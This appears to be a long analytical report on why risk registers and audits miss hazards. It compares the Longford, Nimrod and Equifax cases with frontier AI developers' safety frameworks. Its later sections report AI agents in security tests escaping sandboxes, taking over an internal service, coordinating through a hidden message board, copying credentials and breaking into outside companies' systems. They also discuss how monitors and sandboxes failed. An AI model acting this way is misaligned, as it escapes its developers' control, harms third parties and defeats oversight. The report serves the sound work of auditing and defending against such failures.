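The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has since published its own register of health risks, the *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). When announcing it, the agency described respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk to the country's health security. Under that description, a new coronavirus no longer has to be classed as a kind of flu to be included. The government says the agency's method includes both scenarios in which countermeasures work and scenarios in which they don't.

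The Inquiry wanted to end the arrangement in which one department leads preparations for an emergency that affects the whole country. The government kept it and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role, arguing that the department closest to a risk understands it best. That argument is reasonable for scoring risks, but less convincing for measures that the lead department can't order, such as closing schools or paying people to stay at home.

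The government also said that by 2026 it would try assessing risks by how prepared the country is instead of how likely an event is. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended this in 2021, arguing that likelihood is often too uncertain to set priorities by. Preparedness is easier to check than likelihood, since an inspector can, for example, count protective suits. Planners still need some estimate of likelihood, because without it they have no reason to prepare for a flood before a meteorite strike. The government's other commitments included a response plan for respiratory disease, £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection, and a pandemic exercise in 2025.

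### Black swans and weak boards

Several witnesses and government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 had been a "black swan", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for a catastrophe beyond anyone's experience or reasonable expectation. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even one on a pandemic scale.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven uses the term more broadly, for an extreme event that is surprising given what people know. He distinguishes three kinds: events unknown to everyone, including scientists; events missing from the analysts' list but known to somebody else; and events on the list that the analysts ignore because they consider them very unlikely.

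Aven's scheme divides absent hazards more finely than a register can. Volcanic ash belongs to his middle kind because the aviation industry knew about it but the people who compiled the list did not. A hazard unknown to everyone would also be absent, but nobody could blame a register's compilers for that. His last kind, known hazards judged too unlikely to matter, overlaps with underscored hazards. The ruled-out chute failure at Oroville fits it well, but Macondo doesn't, because the engineers there misjudged severity.

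Aven's scheme doesn't cover unmitigated hazards, because they don't surprise anyone who has read the register. Ireland's health service, for example, had put the probability of a serious cyber incident at 75%. Calling such an event a black swan would excuse the people who had recorded the risk.

*Roads to Ruin* (Atkins, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2011), written for Airmic, a British association of risk managers, examined 18 case studies of corporate crises, including Enron, Northern Rock and Texas City. It found seven underlying weaknesses: boards without the skill to control executives, boards that failed to see important risks, poor leadership on culture, poor communication, excessive complexity, bad incentives, and a "glass ceiling" that stops risk managers and internal auditors from reporting on risks created by their superiors.

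These weaknesses explain why a register fails, and a single weakness can produce any of the three types. At Oroville, poor communication kept evidence about the rock out of the reviews. At National Grid, a warning reached the company's system but nobody took the required action.

The glass ceiling is more closely tied to one type, the absent hazard. A risk manager who can't write "the chief executive ignores bad news" in a register has to leave it out, even if everyone in the building knows about it. Atkins and colleagues thought most of their seven weaknesses were beyond the reach of existing risk analysis and outside the remit of typical risk managers.

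Their evidence is better for showing how such weaknesses cause harm than for predicting a crisis. They chose companies that had already suffered one, so they can't tell how many others had a dominant chief executive or a timid board without coming to harm. They also had trouble sorting their cases, because some categories were consequences, such as loss of life, and others were causes, such as management behaviour. Several crises fell into more than one category. The delay to the Airbus A380, for instance, could count as a computing failure, a supply chain failure or a management failure.

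## What audits found before disasters of each type

Many audits fail for ordinary reasons, though internal auditors may also keep quiet about risks that their superiors create. Auditors or advisers checked safety or security work before the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant, on a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and at the US credit bureau Equifax. The hazard was absent from the risk register at Longford, scored too low on the Nimrod and left unmitigated at Equifax. Only Equifax's auditors reported the weakness that later contributed to the disaster.

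### Longford

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, processed natural gas at Longford in Victoria. On 25 September 1998, the pumps that sent warm oil through Gas Plant 1, the oldest on the site, stopped, and operators could not restart them. According to Clarke (2000), who summarizes the official findings, the operators also failed to shut off the flow of cold liquid because they did not recognize the danger. Without the warm oil, a heat exchanger frosted over. Steel can turn brittle when it gets that cold, and the exchanger cracked when workers later got the warm oil flowing again. The escaping vapour drifted 170 metres before it ignited.

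Two employees died and eight suffered serious injuries. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports 1.4 million affected households and a cost of about $1.3 billion.

The state government set up a Royal Commission, which published its findings the following year in *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson and Brooks, 1999). Esso had blamed its workers, particularly one control panel operator. The Commission rejected this and concluded that Esso had failed to give its employees the knowledge they needed. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which is hostile to the company but quotes the findings directly, reports that the Commission also blamed a lack of "adequate procedures for the identification of hazards" in Gas Plant 1.

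The missing procedure was a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant one pipe and vessel at a time and asks what would happen if there were no flow, reverse flow, too much pressure or too little heat. At the exchanger, considering "no flow" of warm oil would have led the team to ask how cold the steel could get. Esso had planned a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 but never carried it out. Exxon conceded in an internal report, described in Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999), that a detailed study might have identified the low-temperature hazard. The study could also have missed it, because HAZOP teams sometimes overlook hazards.

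About six months before the explosion at Esso's Longford plant, corporate auditors declared the plant's process safety management system to be in order. H2tools, a safety website that describes the accident without naming the plant, contrasts that verdict with the significant deficiencies investigators found in hazard analysis, training, documentation and management oversight. The Commission considered Esso's computer-based management system world class, but thought staff relied too much on ticking the boxes it specified. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that the Commission called the system's paperwork "repetitive, circular, and impenetrable". Clarke adds that the system had become an end in itself.

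An audit of a management system mainly checks whether the company has a procedure for each thing the system requires and whether staff use it. Esso could have had a good procedure for hazard studies while its oldest plant had no study. To notice the missing study, an auditor needed to compare a list of the site's plants with a dated list of completed studies. Either the auditors never made this comparison, or they saw the gap and did not think it serious enough to change their verdict. A planned study may have reassured them that someone was already dealing with the problem.

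The auditors could not have seen every warning, because the site had an incident involving low temperatures in August 1998, after they had left. Clarke says that Esso either ignored such incidents or analysed them only for their effect on production. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), in a case study for insurers, also criticizes the company for neglecting process safety indicators and for lacking "chronic unease".

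Esso's managers had planned the HAZOP, so they already knew it was outstanding. Reporting the gap could still have informed Exxon's executives, who had the authority to set a deadline and ask why the plan had slipped.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto part of the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from the engines. The fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, according to a speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the government's review of the loss.

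The Nimrod's safety case should have dealt with this hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

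The safety case did include the fire, under hazard H73, which covered the cross-feed duct and a connected duct for the aircraft's supplementary cooling pack. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, reports that BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified", meaning that the work was unfinished and the hazard had no rating. In total, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The Ministry's project team later rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

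The crew had no way to fight a fire in that part of the aircraft, so the team could not have defended that rating by arguing that the crew would probably survive. It had to assume that a fire was extremely unlikely. A fire could start only if leaking fuel touched a hot surface, and the RAF had evidence about both leaks and hot surfaces. Nimrods had leaked fuel before, and Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, lists the lack of alarm at those leaks among the deeper causes of the accident. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

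Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake. He said the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if the team had known what it knew by the time of the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The team could have looked up the leaks, the burst duct and the lack of fire suppression in 2005, though the exact path of the leaking fuel may well have been hard to predict.

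QinetiQ endorsed the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports or checking how the hazards had been rated. It had never clarified what its own role was. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed its work on the case, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ's representative had not been properly briefed and asked no searching questions. The project team had not read the reports carefully either, and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

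BAE Systems' conduct at those meetings only partly explains this. The reports showed which hazards were still open, and anyone who counted would have found that about four in ten were unfinished. Counting them would have taken an afternoon and required no knowledge of aircraft. Judging whether H73 was really tolerable was harder, because it meant checking the leak records and probably looking inside the fuselage, but a reader who had noticed the open entries would have known where to start.

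### Equifax's patching audit

Equifax collects financial data on consumers and sells credit reports to lenders. When a software maker discovers a security weakness in its product, it usually issues a patch, an update that fixes it. Companies then have to find every machine running the product and install the patch before criminals exploit the weakness.

In 2015 Equifax's internal auditors reviewed how the company patched its software and found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities still unpatched, including more than 1,000 on systems that outsiders could reach. Staff were missing the deadlines in the company's patching policy. The auditors described an "honor system" in which those responsible for a machine were expected to install patches and nobody checked that they had. Equifax also lacked a complete inventory of its computers and software. The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting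 cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the company's controls were "not adequately designed".

The Senate subcommittee that investigated the breach found that Equifax never did a follow-up audit and that several of the problems remained in 2017.

That March, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites, announced a serious weakness and issued a patch. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) reports that the Department of Homeland Security sent a warning on 8 March, and that Equifax's security team emailed it to more than 400 people the next day, telling anyone who ran Struts to install the patch within 48 hours. But the developer who knew that a website for consumer disputes used Struts was not on the mailing list, and his manager, who was, didn't forward the email. Equifax then scanned its systems for the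 weakness but didn't find it.

Attackers got in through that website in May and stayed for 76 days, taking data on 148 million people. Equifax had a device for inspecting the site's network traffic, but it had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic immediately.

In 2015, auditors found that Equifax had no complete inventory and didn't check whether patches were installed. They couldn't have named the Struts weakness, which nobody had announced yet, but their findings were more useful because a company with these two gaps will sooner or later miss an important patch, whatever product it affects. Equifax missed the Struts patch in 2017 for both reasons.

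Equifax disputed the House report, telling SC Media that it had found "significant inaccuracies" during the few hours it had for review. Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, told the Senate subcommittee that suffering a breach did not mean the company had failed to take cybersecurity seriously. His argument has some merit, because Equifax had a patching policy, a team that circulated warnings and auditors who did their job. The House report also came from the committee's Republican majority staff. But neither point refutes the 2015 findings, which Equifax's own employees wrote two years before Congress took an interest.

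### What each audit compared with what

| Organization | What the auditors or advisers did | What would have exposed the fault | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esso, Longford | Assessed the safety management system | Comparing a list of plants with a list of completed hazard studies | The system was in order |
| RAF Nimrod | Attended meetings without reading the reports | Comparing the rating of H73 with leak records and the aircraft | They supported the safety case |
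| Equifax | Compared the patching policy with the state of the computers | The comparison they made | Controls were inadequate, with over 8,500 weaknesses unpatched |

Comparing documents with a standard is the cheapest kind of audit. An auditor checking the varnish plant's register against ISO 31000 would find an owner, a score and a review date in every row, and could truthfully report that it followed the guidance even though the new pump had no row. This method can detect an absent hazard only if the auditor also has a list of what the register should cover, drawn from another source. That source could have been a site plan at Longford, and purchase records would work for the varnish plant because they would show that a pump arrived in April.

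To test a score, an auditor has to obtain the evidence behind it and know enough to interpret it. At the varnish plant, this means asking for the maintenance log and the pump's manual and recalculating the expected rate of fires. Nobody did the equivalent for the Nimrod. Its loss shows how easily an organization can believe that such a check has taken place, not that the check would have failed. Haddon-Cave listed audits that examine only the process among the common faults of safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority, the UK's regulator of military flying, now devotes a chapter of its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to such pitfalls, using the Nimrod as an example.

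Promised measures are the easiest to test, provided the auditor has access to the system. An auditor can check whether a computer has a patch, or hold a gas sample under a vapour detector and see whether the pump stops. This helps explain why Equifax's auditors could give a number while Exxon's gave a general verdict. But Equifax had no complete inventory of its computers, so its auditors could count unpatched weaknesses only on the ones somebody knew about, and the true number was probably higher than 8,500.

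The type of comparison may not be the whole explanation, because the three groups also differed in independence, though not as one might expect. Equifax's auditors worked for the company they criticized, while QinetiQ was an outside firm that the Ministry had brought in for its independence. Independence removes one reason for an adviser to stay silent, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the reports.

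Auditing more often doesn't necessarily help either, because auditors who use the same checklist each year are likely to miss the same things. If auditors had an independent 30% chance of noticing a missing hazard study each year, they would have about a 66% chance of noticing it within three years. But if they miss the same things each time, the chance stays close to 30% however many audits they do.

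### From a finding to a repair

An audit prevents a disaster only if the auditors detect the fault and the organization then corrects it in time. Suppose auditors detect 60% of serious faults at some company and managers correct half of those. The company then removes 30% of its serious faults through auditing. If it hires better auditors and raises detection to 90%, it removes 45%. If it keeps the same auditors and corrects 90% of what they report, it removes 54%. (The figures are invented, but most organizations probably find it easier to commission another audit than to finish acting on the last one.)

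Auditors at Equifax had already identified the weakness in the patching process, so better detection would have added little. Similarly, auditors at Texas City had called the refinery's equipment "poor" eighteen months before the explosion.

Preventing the Longford disaster would have taken several more steps. The auditors would have had to report the missing HAZOP, Esso to carry it out, the HAZOP team to think of the cold exchanger, and managers to act on the result by changing the equipment or training the operators. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, all four would happen only about 41% of the time.

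Someone other than the responsible manager also needs to decide when a finding is closed. If Equifax's IT managers had reported in 2016 that patching had improved, the auditors could have repeated their count and compared it with the original 8,500. They could also have checked how many of the affected computers had a particular recent patch. Without a second audit, the company had no independent way of telling whether its managers had fixed the problem. The House committee blamed unclear lines of authority for the gap between Equifax's IT policies and what its staff did, and that lack of clarity would have made it harder to determine who was responsible for an overdue finding.

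Three cases can show how audits miss problems, or find problems without anything changing, but they do not give detection rates. If Exxon's auditors had noticed the missing study and Esso had completed it, there would have been no Royal Commission and probably no public record of the audit.

None of the three investigations tried to measure a detection rate. To do so, researchers would have to send a stronger team to a random sample of audited sites, most of which never had an accident, to look for serious faults that the original auditors missed. They could measure how often faults are corrected more simply, by taking a sample of old findings and checking on site how many of the faults remained a year later. The standing board that Hendron and colleagues proposed after Oroville would start to produce figures of this kind for dams if it chose the reviews at random and not because something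 had already gone wrong.

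## What AI developers list as risks

To find the kind of gap that Exxon's auditors missed at Longford, an auditor at a frontier developer would need a list of what the company considers dangerous. Developers spread the kinds of information that the varnish plant put in one row across several documents, some of which outsiders never see.

A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tracks, the thresholds at which it will act and the safeguards it plans. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 frameworks. All of them deal with accountability, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

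A risk report applies the framework to particular models at a particular time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for the timing, contents, redaction and external review of these reports. OpenAI writes a similar report on each model its legal framework covers, and reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months. Developers also publish a system card when they launch a model. It gives the results of the model's safety tests and is the nearest public equivalent to a risk register's score column.

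Developers keep some of their risk documentation internal. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals, is redacted, but full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) get the full text. OpenAI says it documents why it accepts each model's remaining risk and what could make that reasoning out of date. A hazard missing from the public documents may still be listed in an internal one, as volcanic ash may have been in Britain's classified assessment.

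### What each developer tracks

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks the company itself considers most serious. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets its legal duties.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows almost the same steps as ISO 31000. The company identifies risks, assesses them before accounting for any safeguards, and then reduces them. The online summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* lists the risk categories in the framework's third version. Another summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, describes who approves a release.

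| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Own framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement. Legal framework: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Catastrophic risks from its models, covered in periodic risk reports | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, faster AI research, misalignment |
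| How it sets severity | "High" and "Critical" capability levels; three tiers in the legal framework | Capability levels in the first policy; risk reports since February 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower "tracked" levels since April 2026 |
| Who oversees it | An internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets briefings and can request outside review | An internal body approves a safety case before broad release |
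| Promised safeguards | Isolated test environments, access controls, monitoring; no release if the remaining risk is too high | Goals in the roadmap | Safeguards that start before a model reaches a critical level |

The lists differ, even within one company. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its legal framework but not among the tracked risks in its own framework, and calls its approach to this risk "exploratory". Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also treats misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a separate risk. OpenAI assigns the hazards closest to misalignment to "research categories" in its own framework, and studies them without the thresholds that apply to tracked risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on two of these categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly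 on a test).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the list practical, because nobody can enforce a threshold they can't test. But it also means a hazard can stay off the main list because the tests for it are poor.

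The legal framework is vague about who owns the risks. OpenAI makes one of its companies responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's code, and refers readers to an appendix of its own framework for more detail. An auditor would want to know which person can stop a test when a model starts misbehaving.

### Thresholds instead of probabilities

A capability threshold describes what a model could do, or help someone do. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability of harm for most categories in its legal framework, but it publishes tiers, not the estimates.

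Thresholds avoid false precision about events that have never happened. OpenAI has also cautiously treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But how often harm occurs also depends on how often a model tries something dangerous, how often the safeguards fail and how many times people run the model.

Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and the environment stops 90% of attempts. On average, there would be 0.01 escapes in a thousand runs and 10 in a million. The model's capability rating would be the same in both cases, and its developer could truthfully describe the rate of attempts as low.

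### What the law requires developers to record

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework lists the same four. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, record their assessments and safeguards in a report on each model, justify accepting the risk that remains, and report serious incidents.

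Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of several listed ways, including a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must also explain how they manage such risks from models they use only internally.

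New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

GovAI notes that all three sets of rules built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. OpenAI, in turn, wrote its second framework to meet the rules. A shared list makes it harder for a developer to forget a familiar hazard, but someone still has to look for dangers specific to each laboratory, such as a shared service that connects a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

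The legal definition also requires severe harm, and OpenAI's own framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An intrusion into another company's computers would normally fall far below both thresholds. It could still be evidence that something worse is possible, like the undetected kick on the Deepwater Horizon six weeks before the blowout.

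### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate across separate runs.

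The agents found a way to do both through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to their test. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a smaller part.

OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident that gives the dates of the earlier warnings, so readers can compare them with what the company was telling the public at the time.

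| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get unintended internet access. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes its legal framework, which states that models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections |
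| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. They advise that stopping the test isn't required |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 9 July | The GPT-5.6 system card reports more unrequested actions than with the previous model, but says "absolute rates remain low" |
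| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |

OpenAI's public documents covered the hazard, but only loosely. The loss of control entry in its legal framework includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". Anyone who followed up on that entry would have asked whether a model could escape its sandbox and what it could then reach.

The hazard could be called absent because the framework covers only severe harm, and covers models used internally only "in some cases". The cyber entry mostly concerns people who use a model to attack others. OpenAI also listed its sandboxes, alongside employee screening, as a safeguard against insider threats, so someone checking the sandboxes might have considered theft by staff but not escape by the model itself.

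OpenAI described most of its loss of control tiers as exploratory and had not published a tier for either model. The closest public rating is in the system card, which sorts misbehaviour into levels from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or getting around security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor. In one case, it found login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

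The low rate came from simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work. The security test differed from that work because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the agents could spend a very large amount of reasoning on them. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the July incident, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI had noted in the card that the misbehaviour seemed to come partly from the model's persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Boeing made a similar mistake when it tested pilots without the alarms they would face in a real failure.

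The missing safeguards made the difference larger. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. If a model misbehaves in 1 out of 10,000 runs with those protections, a hundredfold increase would mean 1 in 100 without them. In the earlier example, a thousand runs would then produce one escape on average instead of 0.01.

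By 7 July OpenAI also had direct evidence. Its agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the package service in June, and its staff had traced the June activity to this same test. The on-call staff's decision to let the run continue was close to a recorded risk rating, and it was too low for what they had found. The primary label is therefore **underscored**, but it is provisional because OpenAI has not published its internal registers.

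The agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and nobody could have entered those flaws in a register. But agents had already escaped through the service once, and OpenAI could have kept the tests on hold until it knew why agents kept attacking the service and whether they were working together. According to the technical report, the leaders handling the July response didn't understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified one on 27 June. The information wasn't passed on, much like the evidence of weathered rock at Oroville.

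The secondary label is **unmitigated** because the sandbox did not restrict outgoing connections in the way OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The monitors are the best argument for a different primary label, because a company that builds them takes the hazard seriously. Its internal register may have rated the hazard high even though the monitors were not yet used on the security tests.

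The public list left out the hazard of agents working together. OpenAI's loss of control tiers describe what a single model can do, but these agents shared discoveries, divided up work and took instructions from one another across separate tests. One agent hesitated over attacking an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Anyone assessing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

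Most of the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains, the company asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account is still unflattering enough to be fairly believable. In its summary, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it writes only that they "could have".

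### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) of its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed vulnerable shared services and cut standing access privileges.

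OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so OpenAI has a reason to cut it back later, and an auditor could check for this by tracking the monitoring budget.

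Some of OpenAI's changes would correct the risk register as well as the safeguards. It is writing severity levels for misaligned behaviour, including unauthorized coordination between agents, with a required response to each level. It is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, which would have mattered on 27 June and 7 July.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its own framework. The company was still using the High and Critical ratings in November, when it rated a new security model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

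When OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour.

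A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved, but containment had failed again. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

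OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company should train frontier models without live internet access and that the July incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. The loss of control entry therefore has a repeated test of whether its main safeguard works, which it lacked in May. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

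### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. The tests were misconfigured, and the earliest breach happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

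The configuration error suggests that a safeguard did not work as planned, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had listed the hazard or how seriously the company had rated it, so there isn't enough evidence to assign even a provisional label.

The risk reports, system cards and test plans in use before each breach would be the deciding evidence. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 2 April, version 3.2 on 29 April and version 3.4 on 8 July. A reader who judged an April breach by the July version could credit the company with a safeguard it had not yet promised, or blame it for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

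Anthropic's response overlapped with OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause reduced the immediate danger, but whether the evaluations are now safe to run depends on what Anthropic changed in their configuration and who checked the changes.

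## What an audit of an AI developer can detect

Unmitigated hazards are the easiest of the three types for an audit to detect, and absent ones are the hardest. An auditor with access to Anthropic's test environment could probably find out in an afternoon whether the company has fixed its security tests, by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Finding out whether Anthropic had rated the danger too low before the first breach in April would take weeks of reading. Finding a danger that nobody at the company has thought of could take far longer, and the auditor wouldn't know when to stop looking.

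### Tracing promised safeguards

The auditor first lists every safeguard the developer has promised in its framework, system cards and safety goals. For each one, the developer should be able to name the person in charge and produce a record of the money or computing power spent on it, its current settings and the result of its last test. The auditor then tries to defeat each safeguard. For example, if the developer promised a sandbox with limited outgoing connections, the auditor starts an agent inside one and tells it to fetch an outside web page.

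A large developer may have too many safeguards for anyone to test them all. Suppose it has promised 60, and 6 of them are missing or don't work. If an auditor picks 10 at random, the chance that the first one works is 54/60. If it does, the chance for the second is 53/59, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 32% chance that all ten work, so the auditor has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the six. Testing 20 raises the chance to 92%.

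If only one safeguard is missing, a sample of 10 has a one-in-six chance of including it, and the missing safeguard may be the sandbox. It therefore makes sense to test every safeguard whose failure could be disastrous and sample the rest. The auditor has to draw the sample, because the developer could pick only safeguards that work.

Testers have already found faults during short visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks and had also found new weaknesses. Neither exercise gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses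 the testers missed.

A safeguard can pass its test and still cover too little. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. A perfect monitor that reads a random 10% of sessions has a 10% chance of catching a single bad session, and about a 65% chance of catching at least one if there are ten bad sessions.

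An auditor can also test a safeguard in the wrong place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. An auditor who tested OpenAI's monitors on its internal coding work in June 2026 could have found them working well and learned nothing about the unmonitored security tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. The settings can also change after the audit, for example when an engineer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter.

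Vague promises are also an obstacle, because an auditor can't record a company as failing to do something it only said it might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

### Rescoring from raw results

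To test a score, the auditor gives the raw results to a second team that hasn't seen the developer's score. The team writes down its assumptions, works out its own score and then compares it with the developer's. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors. The second team needs full transcripts of the test runs (including the failed ones), the wording of any surveys, a version of the model without its safeguards, and time with the people who ran the tests.

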